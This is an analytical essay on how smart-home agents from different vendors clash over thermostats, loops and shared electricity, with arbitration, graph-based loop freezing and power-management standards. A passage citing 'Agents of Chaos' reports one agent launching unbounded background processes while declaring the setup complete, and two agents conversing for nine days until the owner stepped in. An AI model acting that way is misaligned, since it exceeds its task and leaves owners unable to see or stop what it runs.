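In the researchers' own tests, the system accepted 99–100% of decisions, and at that level the acceptance rate hardly affects which agent wins. If two agents are both at 100%, a priority lead of 0.2 adds 0.08 to the higher-priority agent's score. Each percentage point of conflict rate lowers an agent's score by 0.003, so the lower-priority agent can win only if its conflict rate is more than about 27 percentage points lower. This would put an energy manager that shares almost every device in the house at a disadvantage, because it will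 have many conflicts however well it behaves. If the agents came from competing vendors, a company could try to improve its agent's record with a stream of harmless commands.

The residents' controls are more convincing. One slider trades comfort against energy saving, and another trades security against privacy. Moving the first slider fully towards comfort lowers the energy agent's priority from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the climate agent's from 0.5 to 0.6. The priorities of the safety and health agents don't change. Residents can therefore express a preference once instead of answering a question about every clash, but they can't rank comfort above a smoke alarm.

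Rangila and colleagues report that the arbitration resolved all conflicts between agents. The last stage always produces a winner, so the design almost guarantees this result. They don't say how many conflicts occurred, which stage settled them, or whether a resident would have agreed with the results. The agents ran on Google's Gemini models in simulated homes, and one set of tests had 16 devices in four rooms.

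### Letting the agents bargain

The best recent comparison of negotiation with simpler methods used a simulated electricity network. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, control of the same diesel generators and batteries. At the busy hour in the test, the cost agent would run the generators and discharge the batteries to keep electricity cheap, while the resilience agent would save the diesel and charge the batteries to keep reserves for an emergency.

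The researchers compared three ways to settle the dispute. In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers. In mediation, a third language-model agent collected their offers and proposed compromises. In the fixed procedure, a formula replaced the language-model mediator. Agents could explain their offers without revealing their private goals, which competing companies might prefer.

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials and scored each agent from 0, its worst possible outcome, to 1, its best.

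| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of the opening offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every method beat splitting the difference, because the agents had different priorities. The cost agent gave up diesel and kept some battery power. Direct negotiation did best overall, and its results were efficient, meaning neither agent could have done better without making the other worse off. But the results varied a lot between trials and were often lopsided. More structure made them steadier and fairer, but somewhat less efficient.

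In a sample trial of each method, direct negotiation reached agreement in five rounds and mediation in nine. The fixed procedure timed out after ten rounds without agreement because the resilience agent offered less and less flexibility and refused to let the batteries discharge. The procedure's latest average was then imposed by default. Any household version would also need a default for when agents fail to agree. If each round took as long as one model call in HearthNet, nine rounds would take 9 to 45 seconds, which is fast enough for charging a car overnight.

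Both agents came from the same laboratory and had instructions to seek a compromise. Competing vendors could teach their agents to bargain harder, and the fixed procedure gives them a reason to. In each round it takes a weighted average of the offers, and an agent earns more weight by moving closer to the previous average:

> weight = distance of the opening offer from the last average ÷ distance of the current offer from the last average

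With two agents and a single temperature, the average starts halfway between the opening offers and stays there, however much either agent concedes on its own side of that midpoint. The extra weight an agent gains by conceding exactly cancels the shorter distance between its offer and the midpoint. If the voice assistant opens with 20 degrees, its true preference, and the energy manager opens with 17, the room ends up at 18.5. If the assistant opens with 23 instead, the room ends up at 20. Poudel and colleagues' experiment didn't test such exaggeration. Its agents shared several devices, and each took its opening offer from a tool that calculated its true preference.

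### Commands that go around the coordinator

All these designs assume that every command passes through one coordinator. Wilson's manager sits on the gateway, HearthNet's adapters check only the commands that reach them, and S5-SHB gives its agents a single gateway to the devices. Poudel and colleagues send all settings through one pipeline before they reach the equipment. A heat pump with its own internet connection breaks this assumption. The coordinator may grant the voice assistant a lease on the heating until nine o'clock, but the heat-pump company's servers can turn the heating down at five past seven without a lease, and the coordinator may not detect the change until the room gets cold.

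Kolberg and colleagues expected in 2003 that most services would run on a gateway in the home, but they also listed providers' servers and the appliances as likely places. Wilson acknowledged that commands could bypass the manager, which would lead to clashes. He knew of no way to prevent this for X10, an old standard that sends simple commands over a home's electrical wiring. I think the risk of commands bypassing the manager is the most serious objection to run-time arbitration in a house full of internet-connected products from six companies.

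The owner could close the other routes by choosing devices that accept local control and blocking their internet access at the router. This is reasonable for lamps and blinds, but a heat pump or car charger might lose updates, remote repairs or a cheap electricity tariff. Some devices can't be run this way. HearthNet needs its phone agent because certain makers allow access only through their own apps, and if such an app works through the maker's servers, blocking those servers would shut out the coordinator too.

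A coordinator can also watch for changes it didn't authorise. In Wilson and colleagues' system, when somebody pressed a button on the video recorder, the manager recorded the device's new state even if it caused a clash. A coordinator could do the same when a vendor's server changes a device, then hold back later commands that would make the clash worse. This limits the damage but comes too late to prevent a false alarm. If the coordinator reverses the change instead, it and the vendor's server may keep overriding each other.

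The vendors could agree to get permission before their agents act. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's platform identifies every user and provider who must approve each operation. The heat-pump company's servers could likewise request a lease from the house before changing the temperature. This needs no new invention, but a company would have to accept that a competitor's agent may sometimes take priority on the company's own machine.

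The strongest reply is to put the check in the device, because every command has to reach it. A thermostat could reject any change without a valid lease, including one from its maker. The check runs so quickly on HearthNet's hardware that even a cheap chip could probably handle it. The hard questions are who may issue leases, how a device recognises that issuer, and what the device should do when the issuer is offline. The maker also writes the device's software and can leave itself a way around the check, so someone independent would have to test for one.

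Simple limits are easier, since one company can add them without anyone else's agreement. S5-SHB has device-level fallback rules that respond to temperatures above 30 degrees or below 16, and to smoke, gas and flooding. They work even if every language model is unavailable. A temperature rule like this wouldn't choose between 20 degrees and 17, but it could stop a dispute between agents from freezing the pipes.

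A check inside one device can't detect clashes that pass through the environment. The blinds' motor could verify that the climate service has a valid lease, then move the blinds and set off the burglar alarm. The 2003 scheme prevents this with a lock on the variable for movement in a room, but no single device owns that variable. If the alarm signalled to other devices when it was armed, the blinds could enforce the limit suggested earlier and stay still. This wouldn't need a central coordinator, but it would work only for blinds whose makers had planned for it.

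## Finding and stopping loops

Arbitration settles one dispute at a time, so it can miss a loop, where each command may be reasonable on its own. One of the two failures in Wilson's trials was a loop between two opposing devices.

The smallest example of a loop needs two lights. *Understanding Interactions in the Smart Home* (Callaghan, Zamudio and Chin, 2009) describes a light A that is on exactly when light B is off, and a light B that copies A. A pair of digits gives the state of A and then B, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

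1. Both lights are off (0,0). Because B is off, A turns on.
2. Now the state is (1,0). B copies A and turns on.
3. Now it is (1,1). Because B is on, A turns off.
4. Now it is (0,1). B copies A and turns off, which brings back (0,0).

These rules have no steady state, because it would require both A = not B and B = A. That would make A = not A, which is impossible. So the lights will flash for as long as the rules run, at a speed that depends on how quickly each light responds.

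Holding A on ends the cycle, because B copies A and both lights stay on. This breaks A's rule, since A is on while B is on, but any cure for this loop has to break one of the rules. Holding A on also means that if a resident switches B off, it will come back on.

### Drawing the rules as a graph

Zamudio and Callaghan (2008), in *Facilitating the Ambient Intelligent Vision*, turn this cure into a general method.

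1. Draw a point for each device, and an arrow from one device to another if the second device's rules depend on the state of the first.
2. Find every cycle, meaning every path of arrows that returns to its start.
3. For each device in a cycle, count the devices outside the cycle that its arrows eventually lead to.
4. Lock the device with the lowest count.

"Lock" here means freezing a device in its current state, not giving one agent exclusive control of it, so "freeze" is the clearer word.

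In one simulation, ten devices formed two cycles that shared device 5. Freezing device 5 would have broken both cycles, but many other devices depended on it. The method instead froze devices 4 and 8, which had fewer devices depending on them.

The method works because a network without cycles always converges to one steady state, a result known as Robert's theorem (*Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices*, 2023). A frozen device no longer responds to its incoming arrows, so freezing one device in every cycle leaves no working cycles. *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (2022) describes how such a network settles. The devices that depend on nothing else stay fixed, then the devices that depend only on those become fixed, and so on.

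Callaghan and colleagues tested the approach on a benchmark of 64 simulated devices with random connections. The connections formed 81 loops, and the whole system oscillated until the program froze some of the devices. In *Innovative Locking in AmI* (2011), Amaro, Zamudio and colleagues later stabilised the same benchmark by freezing only five devices. Each time their program froze a device, it crossed off every other loop containing that device, and the loops overlapped so much that five were enough.

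Amaro and colleagues' method probably reduced the number of frozen devices from nine to five. They say the older method froze 55, but their published result for it is a list of 55 ones and nine zeros, and Zamudio and Callaghan had used zero to mark a frozen device.

Even five frozen devices can be a lot in a home. Zamudio and Callaghan admit that freezing causes "some temporary loss of functionality", and their method counts a device's connections without considering how much anybody needs it. A heater scores zero if nothing outside its cycle depends on it, so the method could hold it in its off state in January. Amaro and colleagues gave each device a weight for its importance, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

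*A Comparison between Metaheuristics as Strategies for Minimizing Cyclic Instability* (Romero, Zamudio and colleagues, 2012) adds two sensible limits, freezing at most 20% of the devices and never freezing priority devices such as alarms. It also drops the search for cycles, which takes too much computing when many devices depend on one another or when devices come and go. *Genetic Algorithms and Differential Evolution Algorithms Applied to Cyclic Instability Problem* (Sosa, Zamudio and colleagues, 2013) studies the problem of devices coming and going, which could arise in a home whenever a phone or a car leaves.

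Romero and colleagues' programs try freezing different sets of devices and keep the sets that reduce the oscillation most. The researchers tested seven programs on patterns from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. On one pattern with 289 cells, six programs froze between 26 and 56 cells, and the seventh froze 141, far over the limit of 57. Even the best result disabled 9% of the system. Each program also had 3,000 attempts, which is easy in a simulation but hardly possible with a family's heating.

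### Cycles that settle and cycles that don't

A cycle in the graph means only that a loop is possible. Two lights that copy each other, for example, can both stay on or both stay off, with neither triggering a change in the other.

Richard (2009), in *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks*, proved that sustained oscillation requires a negative circuit, which is a cycle with an odd number of reversals. A reversal is a step where "on" leads to "off" or "more" leads to "less". The two-light loop has one reversal because A does the opposite of B, while two lights that copy each other have none. An installer can therefore follow a cycle around the graph and count its reversals.

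Richard's proof assumes that devices respond one at a time to up-to-date information, which home networks don't guarantee. Zamudio and Callaghan prove that delays can make even two lights that copy each other flash forever. This can happen, for example, if light A's state takes two seconds to reach light B, B's state takes three seconds to reach A, and both lights check their rules every second.

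1. Both lights are off, and somebody turns A on.
2. One second later, A acts on an old report that B is off, and turns off again.
3. Two seconds after the start, B receives the news that A was on, and turns on for one second.
4. Five seconds after the start, that flash reaches A, and the sequence repeats.

The loop's period is the sum of the two delays. Home-battery controllers that act on old meter readings can oscillate for a similar reason. Freezing a device also stops this kind of loop, because a frozen device does not pass the flash on.

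A more serious problem for homes is that the method can miss loops that run through the environment. Zamudio and Callaghan say that sensors can't be part of a loop, because a sensor's state depends on the environment or on people. But a heater changes the temperature that a thermometer measures. They themselves mention heating and air conditioning that keep setting each other off, a loop that runs through the room's temperature. To find it, an installer has to add the temperature to the graph, with an arrow from every device that changes it.

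Adding the temperature creates a new problem, because an ordinary thermostat also forms a loop. The heater warms the room, the thermostat switches it off, the room cools and the thermostat switches it on again. This negative circuit works as intended, but a program that froze one device in every cycle would disable the heating control in every room. Somebody therefore has to mark the loops that the residents want to keep.

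### Can anyone predict a loop?

Callaghan and colleagues write that nobody can predict, in general, whether a set of rules will oscillate. Zamudio and Callaghan call the instability "impossible to predict" because it depends on the rules, the starting state, the delays and what people do.

If the rules are known, fixed and finite in number, and the devices update in a fixed order, a computer can find every loop by starting from each possible state and following the rules until a state repeats. With *n* devices that are each on or off, there are 2ⁿ states. Each state leads to exactly one next state, so the system must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there. *Complexity of limit-cycle problems in Boolean networks* (2020) calls it trivial that every run ends in a steady state or a repeating cycle. The four steps of the two-light loop already cover every state, because two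 lights have only four.

Checking every state becomes impractical as the number of devices grows. Twenty devices have about a million states, which a laptop can check quickly. The 64-device benchmark has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion states a second.

The graph can shorten the search for steady states. In the benchmark, every loop passes through at least one of the five frozen devices. A program could hold those five in each of their 2⁵ = 32 combinations, let the rest of the network settle, and check whether the five devices' own rules would keep them in the states where they were held. These 32 trials would find every steady state. If there were none, the system would have to oscillate, like the two lights. Even if one existed, the program would still have to check whether the system reaches it.

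*Complexity of limit-cycle problems in Boolean networks* proves that deciding whether a network has a repeating cycle of a given length is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Prediction is still possible, but it can take a lot of computing time.

Delays make the search larger, because the program also has to keep track of every message still on its way. If the delays vary, it has to try different orders of arrival, as in IoTSan's test, which ran for a week without finishing.

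A complete search for loops already covers any state a resident can create by flipping a switch. If a resident adds a routine, the rules change and the search has to start again.

In a house with six vendors, the worst obstacles are hidden rules and language-model agents that follow no fixed rule. Both also limit checks before installation. The claim is therefore about right for such a house, but because the rules are hidden or missing, not because of a law of mathematics.

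### A fight that never oscillates

Some agents waste energy by opposing each other without forming a visible loop. Suppose a bedroom has a 2 kW electric heater set to 21 degrees and another vendor's air conditioner set to 20. The air conditioner draws 0.7 kW but removes about 2 kW of heat, because it moves heat outdoors instead of producing it.

The room stays just below 21 degrees. That is too cool for the heater to stop and too warm for the air conditioner to stop, so both run all night. In eight hours they use

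> (2 + 0.7) kW × 8 h = 21.6 kWh

and the temperature hardly moves. Nothing switches on or off and nobody changes a setting. Mathematically this is a steady state, so a search for oscillations would pass it as a success.

The inventory of shared variables does reveal the problem, since one device raises the temperature while the other lowers it. The lock that Kolberg and colleagues designed would prevent both devices from running at once. In a house without that lock, an alert could be set to go off when heating and cooling run together for more than, say, 15 minutes. Without the alert, residents may only find out from their electricity bill.

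### Assistants that set one another off

Loops can also run through speech. The week Google launched its Home speaker, a child playing with a Home and an Amazon Echo got the two talking to each other incessantly, according to MarTech's *How to make Google Home & Amazon Echo talk to each other*. The child's parent had to investigate to find out how.

A UPI story in Gephardt Daily describes how Adam Jakowenko, a Californian, set up a loop between an Echo and a Google speaker. He gave each speaker a calendar event whose title was a question for the other, starting with the other's wake word. When asked about the evening's events, the Echo read its event title aloud. The Google speaker responded with an answer that contained a question for the Echo. Jakowenko posted a video of the loop in November 2016.

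In February 2018, the technology site CNET tried to keep three speakers in a loop for at least 48 hours, using reminders, a calendar and a to-do list. 9to5Google reported that the loop ran for 4 hours and 27 minutes before a pause. By then, Siri had failed twice, Alexa three times and Google's assistant once. *Apple HomePod, Amazon Echo Dot, Google Home Attempt Infinite Loop* (Levytam, 2018) reports that CNET then gave up. The six failures broke the loop about once every 45 minutes, so better speech recognition might have kept it going for longer.

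Jakowenko and CNET planted the wake words on purpose, and the child was trying to confuse the speakers. These cases show that a speech loop is possible, but they don't show how often one starts by accident.

Written messages can also form loops. Zamudio and Callaghan mention automatic email replies that answer each other on mailing lists. Those loops are easy to recognise because the replies repeat, but a language-model agent can write something new each time.

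*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes four attempts to draw language-model agents into loops through Discord, a chat service. The results varied widely.

- An agent called Ash, told to keep checking its files until nothing changed, waited about three minutes and stopped.
- Told to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
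- Ash and another agent, Flux, compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but ended the exchange by itself after about six minutes.
- The researchers told both agents to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It continued until the owner intervened.

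The nine-day exchange would have been hard to catch automatically. It averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a rate limit might never have been triggered. It also wasn't just repetition, because the agents went on to design a protocol for working together. But the agents had been told to keep replying, so this isn't evidence that household agents would start such a conversation unprompted.

The incident that inspired the experiment was a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. An owner who can't see what prompted each message can easily mistake a conversation for a loop.

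*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models eventually became repetitive and stayed that way. The researchers gave the models no instructions and cut each reply off at 50 tokens, so the result may not apply to agents with tasks and longer memories.

Developers can look for some of these loops in advance. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that graphs an agent's code and searches for paths that can repeat a costly operation without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 published agent projects. A vendor could check its own agent this way, but an installer doesn't have the code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list conversational loops as a risk even when one organisation controls every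 agent, and no vendor has that much control over a home.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on the two-light loop | Effect on the heating-cooling fight | Does it need the vendors' cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between heating and cooling targets | None | Prevents it if the gap is wide enough | No, if the residents can set and keep both targets |
| Minimum on and off times | Slows it down | None | Usually, though a hub can delay its own commands |
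| Command limits | Stop it in whatever state it has reached | None | No for commands through the residents' hub, yes for commands from a vendor's servers |
| Marking each command with its origin | Stops it if both agents pass the mark on | None | Yes, from every vendor in the chain |
| Handing over to a person after repeated reversals | Stops it once the person changes a rule or removes an agent | None, without an extra alert | No for detecting the reversals and sending an alert |

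The simplest way to keep heating and cooling from working against each other is to leave a gap between their target temperatures. The gap has to cover the heater's overshoot and any difference between the thermometers' readings. Suppose the heating target is 20 degrees, the heater overshoots by 1.5 degrees, and the air conditioner's thermometer reads one degree too high. The air conditioner then reads 22.5 degrees, so it stays off if its target is 24 but starts if its target is 22. An agent that picks its own targets can close the gap, so the residents also need limits that it can't change.

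Minimum times between changes mainly protect the equipment, because they slow a loop without stopping it. Kolberg and colleagues identify loops as the only kind of sequential interaction that can damage appliances or services. If each of the two lights could change only once every ten minutes, a full cycle would take about 20 minutes, and each light would still come on about 72 times a day.

A command limit stops the flashing, but it may also keep a resident from turning on a light. The limit should therefore exempt commands from people and safety devices, which requires knowing where each command came from.

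An origin mark on each command would record the event that started the chain and the name of every agent that had passed it on. An agent that found its own name in the list would stop the chain. HearthNet, by Zhan and colleagues, traces conflicts along a timeline, which gives one coordinator similar information about the commands it handles. But the mark is lost if any agent fails to copy it, or if an agent responds to a change in room temperature or the sound of another speaker instead of a marked command.

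Developers of single agents already use similar safeguards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining a hard limit, such as 25 steps, with a check for repeated actions and a handover to the user. These safeguards don't transfer directly to a house. The energy manager completes its task in one step when it sets the thermostat to 17, as does the voice assistant when it restores 20, so neither agent gets near the limit. The limit has to apply to the number of changes to the thermostat's setting instead of the steps in either agent's task.

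A small monitoring program could keep that count without help from the vendors, because Matter lets a permitted controller subscribe to changes in the target temperature. It might alert the residents after three reversals in an hour. It should count only changes to the target, not the heater switching on and off, or every working thermostat would trigger an alert.

Once the program finds a loop, the safer course is to leave the thermostat alone unless the room is getting dangerously hot or cold, and let a resident remove one agent's permission to change the setting. If the program wrote its own choice to the thermostat, it would become a third agent competing to control the temperature. Waiting for a resident may mean a few more hours of reversals if the loop is found at three in the morning.

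## Dividing electricity among chargers, batteries and heating

Electricity is the hardest resource for household agents to share, because almost all the devices they control share the same grid connection, meter and tariff. The meter shows only total power, so an agent that reads 10 kilowatts can't tell whether a car, a heat pump or an oven is drawing it, or whether another agent is about to respond to the same reading.

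Homes often have little electrical capacity to spare. Rapson and Shaffer (2025), in *Smooth Operator?*, describe a common North American home panel rated at 100 amps, with 80 usable after a safety margin. A car charger can take 40 of those, leaving 40 for everything else in the house.

### Two agents claim the same spare power

Suppose a house with a 10 kW supply is using 3 kW for cooking and lighting. Its car charger and heat-pump controller come from different vendors, and both check the meter before starting.

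1. Both agents read 3 kW on the meter and calculate that 7 kW is free.
2. The charger starts at 7 kW. At the same moment the heat pump starts and draws 4 kW.
3. Demand reaches 3 + 7 + 4 = 14 kW, which is 4 kW over the limit.

With only the charger running, the house would use exactly 10 kW, and with only the heat pump it would use 7.

The next reading can start a loop. Each agent finds that the house is 4 kW over and cuts its own use by 4 kW, so the charger drops to 3 kW, the heat pump stops and demand falls to 6 kW. Each agent then finds 4 kW free and takes it, and demand returns to 14 kW. Most heat pumps wait a few minutes before restarting, which would stop the loop, but then the charger would take all the spare power and the house might stay cold until the car was charged.

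One simple remedy is a random delay before each start, so that one agent probably reads the meter after the other has begun. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's 2026 slides on energy management list such a delay among the functions of a Matter car charger. The delay works less well with a heat pump that builds up power slowly, because the charger may take a reading while the heat pump is drawing only 1 kW of its eventual 4 kW. Requiring agents to reserve power before using it is safer, but somebody has to keep the list of reservations.

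### A home battery that empties into the car

Many home batteries have a controller designed only to keep the grid meter at zero. It takes its reading from a clamp around the main cable, and if the house starts to import 2 kW, the battery supplies 2 kW. This saves money in the evening, when electricity is expensive.

At night it can waste money. The car starts charging at a cheap rate, the clamp registers the import, and the battery discharges to cancel it. By morning the battery has put 10 kWh into the car. If that energy was meant for a period when electricity costs 25 cents per kWh more, the residents have lost

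> 10 kWh × $0.25 per kWh = $2.50

before conversion losses. Twice a week, that comes to $260 a year.

The loss is much smaller if the battery can recharge before the cheap rate ends. At a round-trip efficiency of 90%, the battery needs about 11.1 kWh to deliver 10 kWh, so at a night rate of 10 cents per kWh, passing the energy through the battery costs only about 11 cents extra.

Home batteries discharging into car chargers is a common enough problem that companies publish instructions about it. Octopus Energy, a British electricity supplier, recommends moving the battery's clamp to a point on the cable beyond the car charger, where it no longer measures the car. Pausing the battery at fixed hours works badly with the company's own car tariff, because the tariff adds cheap periods at times the customer can't predict. *How to stop batteries discharging to EV charger overnight* (Dobson, 2023)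 describes a workaround for Sunsynk batteries. The owner sets a target of 100% charge for the hours when the car charges but doesn't permit charging from the grid, so the battery keeps whatever charge it has. This also requires knowing the hours in advance.

Moving the clamp prevents the battery's controller from detecting the car, so the battery won't help when the car pushes the house towards its supply limit. In *Prevent battery from discharging to E.V*, a thread on a forum for GivEnergy batteries, one owner insists that the only way to stop the battery discharging into the car is to turn off the supplier's smart charging agent.

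### Several controllers correcting one meter

If a house has two batteries from different vendors, both controllers may try to bring the same meter's reading to zero. Whether they succeed depends on how strongly each one reacts.

Call the meter reading at step *t* the error, *eₜ*, with imports positive and exports negative. Each of *n* controllers changes its battery's output by a share *k* of the error. Together they change it by *nk* times the error, so the next reading is

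> *eₜ₊₁* = *eₜ* − *nk* × *eₜ* = (1 − *nk*) × *eₜ*

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, which after *t* steps gives

> *eₜ* = (1 − *nk*)*ᵗ* × *e₀*

The error dies away only if the factor lies between −1 and 1:

> −1 < 1 − *nk* < 1, which means 0 < *k* < 2/*n*

A controller that corrects the whole error at once has *k* = 1. The table shows what happens when someone switches on a 1 kW kettle.

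| Reading | One controller (factor 0) | Two controllers (factor −1) | Three controllers (factor −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 kW | 1 kW | 1 kW |
| After step 1 | 0 | −1 kW | −2 kW |
| After step 2 | 0 | 1 kW | 4 kW |
| After step 3 | 0 | −1 kW | −8 kW |

A single battery controller settles immediately. Two controllers each supply the full 1 kW the house needs, so the house exports 1 kW. Both then withdraw their supply, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With three, the swings double at every step until the batteries alternate between charging and discharging at full power.

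A vendor could choose a smaller share, but the right choice depends on how many other controllers the house has. At *k* = 0.5, two controllers settle in one step and three settle after a few shrinking swings, but four keep oscillating. At *k* = 0.1, up to 19 controllers can settle, which should be enough for any house, but a battery on its own needs 22 steps to remove 90% of an error.

The condition assumes that every controller reads the same meter at the same instant, uses the same share and finishes its correction before the next reading. It also assumes that demand from the rest of the house stays constant and that no battery is full, empty or at its maximum power. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax.

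If the controllers use different shares, the sum of the shares replaces *nk* and must stay below 2. An installer could check this by adding up the shares if vendors published them.

Taking turns makes the controllers much more stable. If each controller reads the meter only after the previous one has finished adjusting, every correction multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), and any share below 2 is stable for any number of controllers. Two controllers with *k* = 1 would then cause no trouble, because the meter would already be at zero when the second one read it.

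Old readings do the opposite. If every controller acts on the reading from one step earlier, the equation becomes

> *eₜ₊₁* = *eₜ* − *nk* × *eₜ₋₁*

and the error dies away only if *k* < 1/*n*, half the previous limit. Even a single controller with *k* = 1 then oscillates, repeating every six steps. The model in *Optimal and resilient coordination of virtual batteries in distribution feeders* (2020) shows the same tendency in more realistic conditions. It has two controllable groups of devices, and the range of stable settings shrinks as the delay in one of them grows from zero to one second.

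The equations describe the batteries' total output but not how the batteries divide it, and their individual outputs can drift apart without the meter showing it. Suppose two controllers each have *k* = 0.5, and one reads 20 watts too high. The true reading settles at −10 watts, so the first controller reads +10 and the second reads −10. At every step, the first raises its battery's output by 5 watts and the second lowers its battery's by 5. With one step a second, after ten minutes the first battery's output has risen by 3 kW and the second's has fallen by 3 kW, while the grid meter shows almost nothing.

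An owner describes much the same pattern in *Enabling VM-3P75 on 2 x multi RS causes power inbalance*, a thread on the equipment maker Victron's forum. Two inverters, which convert battery power for household use, shared one meter. They split the load about equally at first, but their outputs slowly diverged until one was supplying around 3 kW and the other was absorbing it. Another user explained that each inverter was adjusting its output to correct the same meter reading, with no information about the other. A small difference in readings may have caused the divergence, but nobody in the thread measured it. Both inverters came from the same maker and shared one battery, in an arrangement that Victron didn't support.

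Other owners have had similar trouble. nachtraven (2025), in *SMA multiple battery inverter operation*, reports that SMA's home energy manager can operate only one battery inverter, and that a second one will read the manager's meter and oscillate with the first. In *Smart Meter Mode*, a Dutch owner describes their Zendure battery constantly switching between charging and discharging at full power. The app gave the cause as an "unknown energy system" in the home, but the owner had listed no other battery, so the message may have been wrong. These individual complaints don't show how many homes have the problem.

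Some makers avoid unplanned interactions between batteries by using one controller to run several of their own. HomeWizard's meter, for example, can control up to four batteries. This doesn't help an owner whose second battery comes from another company.

### One manager, with offers, limits and refusals

All three clashes are easier to handle if one energy manager reads the meter and the other agents follow its instructions. With 7 kW free, the manager could give 4 kW to the heat pump and 3 kW to the charger. When the water tank is hot an hour later, it could raise the charger to 7 kW. The car would have received 4 kWh less than if it had charged at 7 kW for that hour, and would need about 34 more minutes of charging to make up the difference.

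To divide the power well, the manager needs to know which devices can wait. Matter has a feature for this called Device Energy Management, which the Alliance's slides date to version 1.4. A device can publish a forecast of its power use, and the manager can ask it to start at another time, change its power, pause or resume. The documentation of matter.js, an open-source library for Matter, includes an example from the standard.

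1. The energy manager requests forecasts from the devices in the home.
2. The car charger's forecast shows that it plans to start at 1 a.m.
3. The manager asks the charger to draw more power during certain hours, when electricity is cheaper.
4. The charger may have to draw less at other times so that the car still gets the energy it needs.

The exchange would also solve the battery problem if the manager controls the battery and keeps it idle while the car charges. But according to matter.js, a device only has to describe its power limits and current state, while forecasts and adjustments are optional. Two chargers that support the feature could therefore give a manager very different amounts of control. The power figures can also be rough. matter-smarthome's *Energy Management in the Matter Standard* notes that a device may estimate its consumption instead of measuring it, though it must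 indicate which. A manager working close to the supply limit should leave a margin for error or rely on a whole-house meter.

Under the European standard S2, a device also offers the energy manager a list of ways it could change its electricity use, and the manager picks one. LF Energy, the energy branch of the Linux Foundation, explains that the device can still ignore the manager's signal if it needs to. This option, similar to the right to refuse in Matter's Thermostat Suggestions, is sensible for a heat pump that has to defrost itself. But it means the manager can't treat an accepted plan as a guarantee and has to keep checking the meter.

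A power limit is simpler than an offer, because the manager sets a maximum and the device adjusts its power use to stay under it. Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), announced rules that let the local network operator reduce a car charger or heat pump to 4.2 kW while the network is overloaded, but not switch it off. Customers can let the operator control each device or accept one limit for all of them together. The second option suits a house with an energy manager, which can then give the heat pump more power and the car less.

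The German limit protects the street, and it doesn't necessarily protect the house. In the example with the 10 kW supply, reducing the charger to 4.2 kW still leaves demand at

> 3 + 4.2 + 4 = 11.2 kW

so the manager must enforce a second limit of its own. It also needs a plan for losing contact. SMA says its energy manager can receive a fallback limit along with the normal one, and that the fallback takes effect if the connection to the operator's control box fails. A charger and a heat pump could hold similar fallbacks from the energy manager, chosen so that their sum fits within the supply even if the manager crashes.

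Remedies can also interfere with one another. According to Sungrow's *Via EnWG 14a* help page, turning on the company's German grid-limit mode automatically disables its energy manager's strategies for chargers and heat pumps. An owner who turns on the mode to satisfy the network operator could lose the arrangement that kept the car and the heating from clashing.

The last safeguard is the resident's opt-out. Matter lets people refuse changes made for the grid separately from changes made by their own energy manager. Somebody who needs the car early could refuse a delay that helps the electricity company and still let the manager use the cheapest hours before departure. Vendors could reasonably apply the opt-out only to changes made for savings or convenience. A resident with a 10 kW supply could then insist on charging immediately, but the manager would have to turn something else down to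 stay within that limit.

### Who has adopted what

EEBUS, a protocol from an industry initiative of the same name, has the most clearly documented product support, largely because of the German rule. SMA's energy manager uses it to receive the network operator's limit. Elli (2025), Volkswagen's charging brand, declares support for EEBUS power limits in a charger. The open-source energy manager evcc applies an outside limit to chargers and can include heat pumps and batteries connected through EEBUS, according to its *External Limit (§14a, §9)*. It also records each limit's value, when it applied and the house's power draw when it began.

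Support for one EEBUS function doesn't guarantee support for the others. Kraft's *§14a EnWG compliance for HEMS systems* lists what the energy-management company gridX needs to limit a heat pump under the German rule. The pump must support either two EEBUS functions, one for limits and one for shifting the compressor's work, or the older SG Ready signalling system over a data connection. EcoFlow, which makes home batteries, says it currently uses EEBUS only for limits. Its charger and heat pump meet the German rule only when the house also has an EcoFlow inverter.

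S2 has fewer identifiable products. European standards bodies approved it in 2022 as EN 50491-12-2. EVS's *EN 50491-12-2* (2022), the Estonian edition, says the standard defines the information and the exchanges but not the data format, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to connect their products. LF Energy describes work on a common communication layer and free software libraries to close that gap. ElaadNL (2026), a Dutch centre for research on car charging, has invited manufacturers to test their devices against reference versions of S2 and Matter. Its invitation labels S2 as EN 50631-1, which is not the number its other supporters use, and sends the messages over EEBUS's protocols. Anyone specifying "S2" in a contract should give the full number and the method of communication.

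Google's platform supports a version of Matter recent enough to include the energy features, but a particular charger or heat pump may not offer a forecast.

The European Union has tried to make messages mean the same thing across different systems. The Joint Research Centre's *Code of Conduct on energy management related interoperability of energy smart appliances* (2024) is a voluntary agreement for manufacturers. According to the European Commission, it defines common services and the information they need in a way that works across protocols. "Delay your start by an hour" should therefore mean the same thing over Matter or EEBUS. Matter's energy feature uses the same vocabulary as the code.

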